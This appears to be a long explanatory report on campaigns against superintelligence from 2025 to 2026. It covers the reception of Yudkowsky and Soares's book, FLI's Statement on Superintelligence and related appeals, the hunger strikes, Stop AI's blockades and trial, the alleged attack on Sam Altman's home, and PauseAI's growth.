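Yudkowsky and Soares reached most of their audience through interviews. Around publication day, the journalist Kevin Roose profiled Yudkowsky for the *New York Times* and interviewed him on the podcast *Hard Fork*, and Soares appeared on Bannon's *War Room*. Later interviews included Ezra Klein's podcast, Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, the political show *Breaking Points* and the science communicator Hank Green. MIRI says these appearances have had millions of views. That figure includes repeat viewers and people who left early, but even a small fraction of it would exceed the hardcover sales of the first fortnight. The interviews also reached both Bannon's nationalist right and Klein's liberal listeners within a few weeks.

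Reviewers were divided. Wikipedia's article on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects about twenty reviews. The harshest appeared in the *New York Times* three weeks before publication. In it, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual and said that reading it was like being trapped in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. Adam Becker wrote in the *Atlantic*, which had also published an excerpt, that its authors were earnest and not grifters, but "just wrong". Grace Byron wrote in the *Washington Post* that the book seemed to come from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored".

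The *New Yorker* listed the book among the best of 2025, and the *Guardian* named it among the year's best science and nature books. David Shariatmadari, the *Guardian*'s nonfiction books editor, found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought that anyone who cared about the future had a duty to read its arguments. Tom Whipple, science editor of the London *Times*, found the authors credible and hoped they were wrong.

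Several critics enjoyed the writing but rejected the conclusion. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* called the book extremely readable but its argument "fatally flawed", and thought people would do better to work on problems such as climate change. Ian Leslie had "a lot of fun" with it in the *Observer* but doubted that superintelligence was near or that it would probably kill everyone. Steven Levy of *Wired* thought the scenarios too bizarre to be true, but couldn't be sure that the book was wrong. Someone who read only the reviews would still have learned that the argument existed and that serious people disagreed about it. That was useful to MIRI, which had said it wanted to get people talking and did not expect everyone to accept every claim.

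MIRI had little systematic evidence that the book had persuaded people. In December 2025 it wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. Its staff had noticed, though, that friends and strangers were more aware of the issue and that journalists now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. MIRI still hoped to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked. When a commenter on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* asked how MIRI could tell that a project had succeeded, a MIRI employee replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk" but gave no figures.

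### Readers in government

Bourgon had shared the manuscript with members of Congress, officials and their staff before publication. He said many declined to comment publicly, often after praising it in private. All the security officials in the table above had already left government.

After publication, "various U.S. Members of Congress" told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI did not name them or say what they now thought, so outsiders cannot check the claim, and politicians have reason to be polite to an author they meet. MIRI also found its talks with policymakers much more productive than a year earlier, but said it did not yet know how much action would follow.

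MIRI's staff were also invited to speak to government and UN bodies. In late November 2025 a committee of the Canadian House of Commons asked Bourgon to testify, and the researcher Aaron Scher was asked to address the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board. Scher's subject was how to verify compliance with limits on AI, which MIRI's governance team had been studying independently of the book, so his invitation may owe more to that research than to the book's success.

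## What did the October 2025 statement on superintelligence ask for?

On 22 October 2025, five weeks after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a one-sentence statement for people to sign. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the project must have "strong public buy-in". FLI's web page for the press release now carries a March 2026 date, but Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared on the day of the October launch.

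Far more people signed the statement than had signed the 2023 pause letter, and they came from across politics, religion and entertainment. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

### What the sentence covers

The proposed ban applies to development, so a company could not build a superintelligence even if it kept the system off the market. The ban does not cover other AI. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute favoured controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. The institute did not explain which governments should impose the ban, how inspectors would enforce it or what the penalties would be.

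In a paragraph introducing the statement, FLI describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release's wording, "most cognitive tasks", is a looser test that a developer might meet years earlier.

The scientific condition covers both safety and control, because a safe AI might not be controllable. An AI that treated people well but that nobody could correct or switch off would not meet the condition. The wording also requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, which is a prediction about developers' conduct as well as the technology. A safe method would not be enough if companies were likely to skip it.

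Public buy-in is a separate condition, so people could reject a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe, for instance because it would take their jobs. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description covers the scientific condition but omits the public one.

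FLI lists extinction last among its concerns, after economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and control, and risks to national security. The sentence that people signed does not mention extinction, so they could sign without expecting superintelligence to kill anyone. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for example, explained his support by complaining about AI that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising.

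### How it differs from the 2023 pause

The pause that FLI called for in 2023 would have let companies resume training after six months unless somebody made a case for extending it. The ban in the 2025 statement would continue until those who wanted to end it had persuaded both scientists and the public. Drug regulation places the burden of proof similarly, keeping a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and works.

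In another respect the new demand was milder than that of the 2023 letter, which covered any system more powerful than GPT-4 and so would have halted the next generation of models if obeyed. Nobody had built a superintelligence by October 2025, and a ban on one might have changed little for some time. In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, Mowshowitz noted that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, and argued that on their own forecast the ban would hardly affect AI development in that period. Some developers expected superintelligence sooner. Sam Altman had said in September that it could arrive within five years, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025).

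Mowshowitz also regretted having welcomed the 2023 letter. He wrote that opponents had used it for years to mock anyone who warned about future AI systems, by claiming that they must want an immediate pause. He preferred the new statement because it left ordinary AI development alone.

### Who signed, and who did not

Prominent AI scientists who signed included Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The Future of Life Institute counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories at the launch: Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the disarmament group that won the 2017 Peace Prize. By the end of October there were eight, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

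The political signatories disagree on most other issues. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and seven former members of Congress from both parties. The religious figures included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the American evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

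Prince Harry and his wife Meghan drew the headlines when they signed the statement. Richard Branson, Steve Wozniak, Stephen Fry and the singer will.i.am also signed. Most of these people have no special knowledge of AI, so their support is weak evidence about the risk itself, but it is much better evidence that opposition to superintelligence had not yet become a partisan cause.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who all signed the 2023 extinction statement, are not among the signatories that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has named. Neither is Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter. The only AI company executives FLI listed in its October newsletter were Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, and Peng Zhang. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The new statement asked for a ban on superintelligence, which several of the leading companies were trying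 to build. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had ambitions similar to those of Microsoft's new superintelligence team, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

AFP counted more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities as signatories at the launch. FLI had also opened the statement to the public. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reported more than 2,000 signatures on the first day, and FLI announced 15,000 by that evening. The total was 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about it, had passed 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it, and reached almost 65,000 by the end of the month.

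Growth then slowed. A later total of 71,390 included 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported 134,015 signatures, more than four times the pause letter's total. These numbers partly reflect how many people FLI and its allies could contact. FLI's newsletter alone had over 60,000 subscribers. Because people chose whether to sign, the total also doesn't measure how common their view was.

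### Objections and replies

Much of the early argument took place on X, and Mowshowitz collected it. The main critic was Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. Ball thought the statement was counterproductive, and said that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

One problem is how to define superintelligence in law. Regulators could not wait until an AI outperformed every human, because it would already have been built, so they would have to restrict something they could observe earlier, such as the computing power used in training or a dangerous ability. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark is right that the public can demand a ban before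 the law is drafted, but his example doesn't make the drafting any easier, because nobody can be sure in advance what a training run will produce, whereas a factory inspector can see a child working.

A signatory commenting on Mowshowitz's article thought the ban started too late, arguing that anyone with a true AGI could turn it into a superintelligence by adding hardware to make it think faster or run in many copies. Another reader agreed but doubted that enough people would support a ban on AGI. FLI has since added demands that would be easier to write into law. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, wants governments to license AI companies before they develop or release a system, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. He also wants criminal liability for executives whose systems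 cause significant harm.

FLI did not specify how to judge whether either of the statement's conditions had been met, or who would decide. It left open which scientists count, how many can dissent before there is no consensus, and whether the public in one country can decide for everyone. It released a poll with the statement in which 64% of American adults said superintelligence should not be developed until it is safe, or should never be developed, but it did not propose using a poll to measure buy-in. Scott Alexander defended the vagueness, arguing that people can first establish that they share an aim and then work out specific plans. FLI likewise wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. People who privately hold that view may keep quiet because they fear being alone, and a public list of signatories removes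 that fear.

Alexander's defence works for a petition but not for a law. It also means people with quite different plans could sign. Soares backed the statement even though he would have written a different one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed it but noted that it was not a detailed policy proposal.

Ball objected mainly to banning superintelligence "until proven safe". He could not see how existing research would proceed under such a rule, and said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had imagined that the conditions were there to win over people like Ball. One of Ball's critics maintained that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and thought the realistic standard was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, given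 how much would be lost by not building it.

FLI's sentence requires scientists to agree about how the project will turn out, not to prove it. They could in principle reach agreement from theory and from experiments on weaker systems, but readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book disagree about whether such evidence could ever be good enough. If scientists can learn little about how a superintelligence would behave from tests on weaker AIs, the condition could remain unmet for decades. MIRI would consider that the correct result, while Ball would have reason to call it effectively a permanent ban.

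Ball also worried about the power needed to enforce a ban. He argued that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but that coordination would create a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which he considered worse. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and described the statement as a "Stop AI" letter. Alexander asked why such an organization would be worse than doing nothing, and Mowshowitz denied that these were the only two choices. Another respondent noted that governments already ban unsafe technologies without concentrating power in this way.

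Ball's fear has some basis, since MIRI's draft treaty would allow surveillance of some former AI researchers. How intrusive a ban would need to be depends largely on what it takes to build a superintelligence. Inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of sites if it requires enormous data centres, but they would have to watch far more people if a small group could do it with ordinary computers.

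Even a government that favoured a ban might fear that its rivals would carry on. The technology critic Tristan Harris, who signed, replied that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something it cannot control. He pointed out that Xi Jinping had personally asked for an agreement with Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That precedent is modest because neither country had to give up a technology it expected to bring a decisive advantage. Mark Brakel, FLI's policy director, wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance, so that the United States and China could later make a deal (*We must pressure AI companies*, 2026). His proposal implies that the necessary tools are not ready.

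The political obstacle was at least as large. In September 2026 Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

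### Two related appeals

A month before FLI released its statement, campaigners at the UN launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. In March 2026, FLI and a coalition of unions, religious groups and political organisations published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

| Text | Launch | What signatories want | Deadline or condition | Mention of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines call | 22 September 2025 | An international agreement on uses and behaviours of AI too dangerous to allow | Agreement by the end of 2026 | None |
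| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | In the context paragraph only |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 4 March 2026 | 33 principles for AI, including a ban on superintelligence | Nearly the same two conditions for the ban | None |

The French Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley organised the red lines call. More than 200 people and 70 organisations backed it at first, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The totals later passed 300 and 90. Unlike FLI, the organisers won support from senior people at the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton.

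Pachocki and Clinton risked less by signing, because the organisers left scientists and diplomats to decide where to draw the lines. The organisers' examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and chatbots that pretend to be human. Two others directly concern loss of control: AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, and AI that people cannot immediately shut down. A government could ban both without defining superintelligence.

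The red lines organisers also gave a fuller account of enforcement than FLI did. They proposed a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance. To show that rivals can cooperate, they cited the Cold War treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. But the Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which the treaty had no inspectors to detect.

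Governments had not agreed on red lines by early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline. They came closest on 21 September, when a group of leaders warned of "serious risks to safety and security" in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Testing is a much weaker measure than a ban. On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave countries another year to develop a global framework for AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). By then two of the campaign's organisers had narrowed their immediate request, and urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement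 (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026).

The Pro-Human AI Declaration grew out of several workshops and a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, lists supporters that the earlier appeals had lacked, such as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio signed again. The declaration repeats the October statement's ban on superintelligence with one small change. Before the ban is lifted, scientists must agree that developers *can* build superintelligence safely, rather than that they *will*, so a reliable method would meet this condition even if nobody trusted the companies to use it.

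The other principles are much more familiar, and include protecting children from manipulative chatbots, labelling AI-generated content, preventing AI monopolies and holding developers liable for defects. They give people with no interest in superintelligence a reason to join a coalition that wants to ban it. Some would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, such as requiring off-switches, and independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems.

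That breadth makes the signatures harder to interpret. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, used the same phrase in a supplementary statement before setting out its own priorities, starting with labour rights and collective bargaining. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is among the 908 individual signatories, although in November 2025 he had taken charge of the company's new superintelligence team. He might not see a contradiction, since he had told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating "at all costs" would be a "crazy suicide mission". Microsoft also promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability.

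Ekō has turned the declaration into a public petition, the *Pro Human Declaration*, and hopes to collect a million signatures. Ekō's appeal focuses on billionaires, surveillance, addicted children and disinformation, and does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

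## What happened in the hunger strikes and blockades outside AI companies?

Signing a statement takes almost no effort, and a few campaigners thought the danger justified much more. In September 2025 four men went on hunger strike against the race to superintelligence, three of them outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither company responded publicly. Members of Stop AI had earlier chained shut the doors of OpenAI's headquarters, and in 2026 one of them went to jail for it. By then violence had drawn attention to the protest groups. A co-founder of Stop AI allegedly assaulted a colleague and disappeared, and a man with no known role in any group allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home.

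### The four hunger strikes

Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on 1 September 2025, about two weeks before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. In 2022 he had fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. On his first day outside Anthropic, he left a letter with the lobby's security guard asking the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a meeting.

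It is unclear whether Reichstadter was still acting for Stop AI. Wilkins presented the strike as part of the group's work in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*. But UnHerd reported that Reichstadter had left in August amid internal disputes, and Stop AI later said it had removed him that year.

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a second strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 5 September. Denys Sheremet, a student from Amsterdam, joined him within days. Reichstadter had inspired them but had not coordinated with them beforehand, as Wilkins reported in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*.

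The fourth striker, Samuel Shadrach, was a 24-year-old graduate of IIT Delhi, one of India's leading technical universities. He broadcast his fast from Bengaluru on YouTube and said he would protest in person if someone solved his visa problem and gave him $20,000, according to ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*.

| Striker | Place | Start | Length | Main demand |
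|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Outside Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 September 2025 | 30 days | Anthropic should stop at once and help to end the global race |
| Michaël Trazzi | Outside Google DeepMind, London | 5 September | About a week | DeepMind should promise to halt frontier AI development if all other major companies agree to |
| Denys Sheremet | Outside Google DeepMind, London | A few days later | 16 days | Joined Trazzi's protest |
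| Samuel Shadrach | Online, from Bengaluru | Mid-September | At least 13 days | Binding treaties against superintelligence, above all between the United States and China |

Reichstadter demanded unconditionally that Anthropic's managers and staff "immediately stop their reckless actions". He also wanted the company to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, and he wanted Amodei to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. By the ninth day he had set a more attainable goal, telling Wilkins that he would accept either a halt or an explanation in person.

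Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter did. He wanted Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduces his announcement. Hassabis could have said this without halting any work, since a single refusal by a competitor would have released him from the promise. The statement would still have been useful to campaigners, because a company that fears falling behind has a reason not to stop alone, but that reason doesn't apply if every company stops. The San Francisco Standard attributed the conditional demand to both men, but the three demands that Reichstadter gave its reporters don't include the condition.

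The strikers chose companies whose leaders had admitted the danger. Hassabis and Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the strikers wanted them to act on it. Sheremet pointed out in his announcement that Hassabis had signed, and Reichstadter complained that Anthropic was building a technology that its own chief executive "acknowledges puts my life at risk".

None of the companies conceded. Trazzi stopped after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Sheremet stopped on 23 September. Reichstadter had received no reply from Amodei when he stopped after 30 days. He later explained in Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) that he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down". Shadrach had committed to at least 18 days and was on his thirteenth when ThePrint profiled him.

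The hunger strikes did not force the AI companies to give in, but they did attract public attention. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, had ruled out coercion and thought publicity highly unlikely, because AI safety was not about to become a major public concern and Anthropic wasn't even the best-known AI company. In a later post, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, Trazzi listed coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and said that some DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. When another sceptic doubted that the strike would do more good than harm, he offered a 22-minute documentary in reply.

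Trazzi gave no names or numbers for his supporters at DeepMind, and press coverage does not show that anyone changed their mind. Some attention went to the strikers' health instead of their argument. Commenters on Shadrach's videos mostly worried about what he was doing to his body, and one urged him to stop because "this isn't working".

### The blockades of OpenAI and the trial

Stop AI illegally blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times from October 2024 to February 2025. Its founders had split from PauseAI over breaking the law in protests, which PauseAI's code of conduct forbids along with violence.

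On 22 February 2025 Reichstadter locked the front doors shut with a steel chain and sat down in front of them with other protesters. OpenAI called the police. Officers said the group could keep protesting if it moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business*. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain. The blockade can't have disrupted much work, because it took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, as KQED noted in *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*.

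The prosecution gave Stop AI a better platform. Reichstadter, Sam Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years, faced charges including trespass. They readily admitted blocking the doors and said they were going to trial to raise awareness. Stop AI hoped to put the threat of extinction before "a jury of normal people" for the first time.

The defence also tried to make Altman testify. In November 2025 one of its investigators climbed on stage at a San Francisco theatre, where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served him with a subpoena. This made national news, but the court quashed the subpoena in December. That month police again arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI, for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from the premises, and he spent at least one night in jail.

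Only Kaufmyn stood trial in the first half of 2026. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Protesters rarely succeed with it, since courts generally require an immediate danger that the defendant had no lawful way to avert. Kaufmyn had told reporters that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness.

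In June the jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free-speech concerns, Mishaan said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, which would fall to seven with credit for time served, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service.

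Kaufmyn said the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans", given Russell's testimony. But the jurors weren't deciding whether AI might cause extinction, and one of them could have believed everything Russell said and still doubted that chaining the doors of a closed office would help prevent it.

Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August 2026. Democracy Now! introduced her in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development, although Reichstadter had spent a night in custody earlier. Speaking from jail, she warned that AI systems might take control and "may kill all of us". She then spent longer on surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the use of AI in Gaza.

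Stop AI remained tiny. About 20 members attended its press conference on the first day of the trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to its emailed invitation. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice. After her conviction, she said the group was shifting its attention from company executives to San Francisco's elected supervisors, whom she hoped to win over. The supervisors cannot impose the permanent international ban that Stop AI wants, so at best they could offer political support.

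### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Stop AI began to soften its message in the autumn of 2025. Its members used to carry a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All" and chant "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". Their newly elected leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by the name Yakko, thought people who got too scared shut down. Under Hall, the group talked more about jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons, alongside extinction.

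Kirchner, a 27-year-old former electrical engineering technician, apparently saw this as a retreat. According to UnHerd, he stormed out of a planning meeting in November, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. When he didn't get it, he hit Hall several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him.

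OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November after callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the offices to "murder people", Goldman reports. Kirchner also missed a court hearing that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members of Stop AI say they knew of no specific threat, although one of them had phoned the police as a precaution to warn that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI laboratories. On 22 November the group said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of companies pursuing superintelligence.

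His bicycle and camping gear were missing from his house. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since, and she used the press conference to ask him to get in touch. The evidence against him consists of an alleged assault on a colleague and second-hand reports of threats, and he has not given his own account. Friends told reporters that he had been under great stress and was consumed by the thought of AI harming his sister.

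PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and stressed that it had no connection with him or his organisation. Stop AI reaffirmed its commitment to non-violence and took advice from members of Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, on how activists can look after one another. It held its last public event of 2025 outside City Hall rather than outside an AI company. Members with lanterns prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of AI company employees.

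### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April 2026. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair, and told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors say he had written that he opposed AI companies and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

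Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. His public defender said in July that he had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of a conviction, but his lawyers were not seeking it at that stage. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

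His known links to campaign groups are posts on two online forums, both open to the public:

- **PauseAI.** The group said Moreno-Gama had joined its server on Discord, a chat platform, two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. One, from 3 December 2025, read: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."
- **Stop AI.** The group said he had joined its forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he posted nothing more. This was several months before the attack.

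Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US added that the Discord server was global and separate from the channels her group uses to organise, and that he had never held an official role. These details come mostly from the groups, which have an interest in playing down the connection. Still, Stop AI volunteered that he had asked about violence, and nothing on record shows that anyone in either group knew of a plan, encouraged it or helped him.

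It is harder to say whether anything he read on the forums influenced him. He had evidently sought out people who feared AI, but he may have feared it himself before he joined, and if his lawyer is right about the psychosis, his reasons may be hard to work out. The attack also intensified an existing argument over whether alarming language about extinction invites violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made peaceful organising more important, because such organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

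### What research on other movements suggests

Reichstadter believes that civil resistance works. Social scientists have studied the narrower question of how confrontational protest affects public support. Part of the answer is the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's more extreme groups change support for its moderate ones. The effect can be positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative if people blame the whole movement for what its extremists do.

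Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, ran six experiments in which different participants learned about milder or more extreme versions of a protest. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion, and the extreme tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also became less supportive of its central cause. The drop was largely independent of their earlier politics, and the researchers traced it to people identifying less with the protesters.

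Two of the same researchers found a benefit for other groups in the movement. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the second group they read about varied. When the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and supported it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

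These results are compatible, because people can turn against protesters who block a road and still warm to a more polite group. Both results, however, come from reactions to short written descriptions. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek and colleagues, 2024) examines a real campaign. In November 2022 activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. In surveys of about 1,400 people before and after the protests, support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth than before. The study had no comparable group of people whom the protests could not have reached, so other events that month may explain some of the rise.

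The M25 study is the most relevant to Stop AI, which borrowed its methods partly from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. But Just Stop Oil stopped traffic on one of Britain's busiest roads and led the national news, while most people had probably never heard of Stop AI or the hunger strikers. A radical group can't make a moderate one look better to people who have heard of neither. Even after the far more publicized M25 protest, support for Friends of the Earth rose by less than three percentage points.

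The findings on backlash apply even less well to the hunger strikes. Feinberg and his colleagues counted a protest as extreme if observers saw it as harmful to others or highly disruptive, whereas hunger strikers mainly harm themselves. Some people may find that disturbing, as the forum commenter did, but the study did not test it. The experiments are more relevant to the OpenAI blockades, and suggest that people who heard about the chained doors probably thought worse of Stop AI.

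PauseAI could in theory have gained from the contrast if people could tell the two groups apart. It has much the same goal as Stop AI but rejects illegal tactics, and tactics were the difference that mattered in the 2022 experiments. Participants in those experiments read about two clearly separate organisations, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, a shared history and the same opponents. After the attack on Altman's home, both had to explain publicly that the suspect was not one of theirs.

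## How much did PauseAI grow, and what did it achieve?

PauseAI drew far more people than Stop AI, and it grew quickly from a very small base. A few dozen people joined its protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, and about 1,000 marched with it through London in November 2026. The largest jump came after a departing Anthropic researcher's warning made the news. PauseAI's best-documented success came in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter to Google DeepMind. Google then admitted that it had released a leading AI model before giving it to the government's testers. There is much less evidence for PauseAI UK's suggestion that the letter changed what Google did next.

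### From one founder to a federation

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start PauseAI in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Only two people took part in the British group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in London the same year: Alistair Stewart, who organised it, and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK (Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). PauseAI then timed many of its protests to international AI summits. Before the Seoul summit of May 2024, its supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries.

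PauseAI wants every UN member state to sign a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Large training runs and new model releases would need the agency's approval. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety was guaranteed. Companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so this rule would now halt all frontier training. PauseAI suggests requiring approval for models above, for example, one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That threshold is very low, since OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019.

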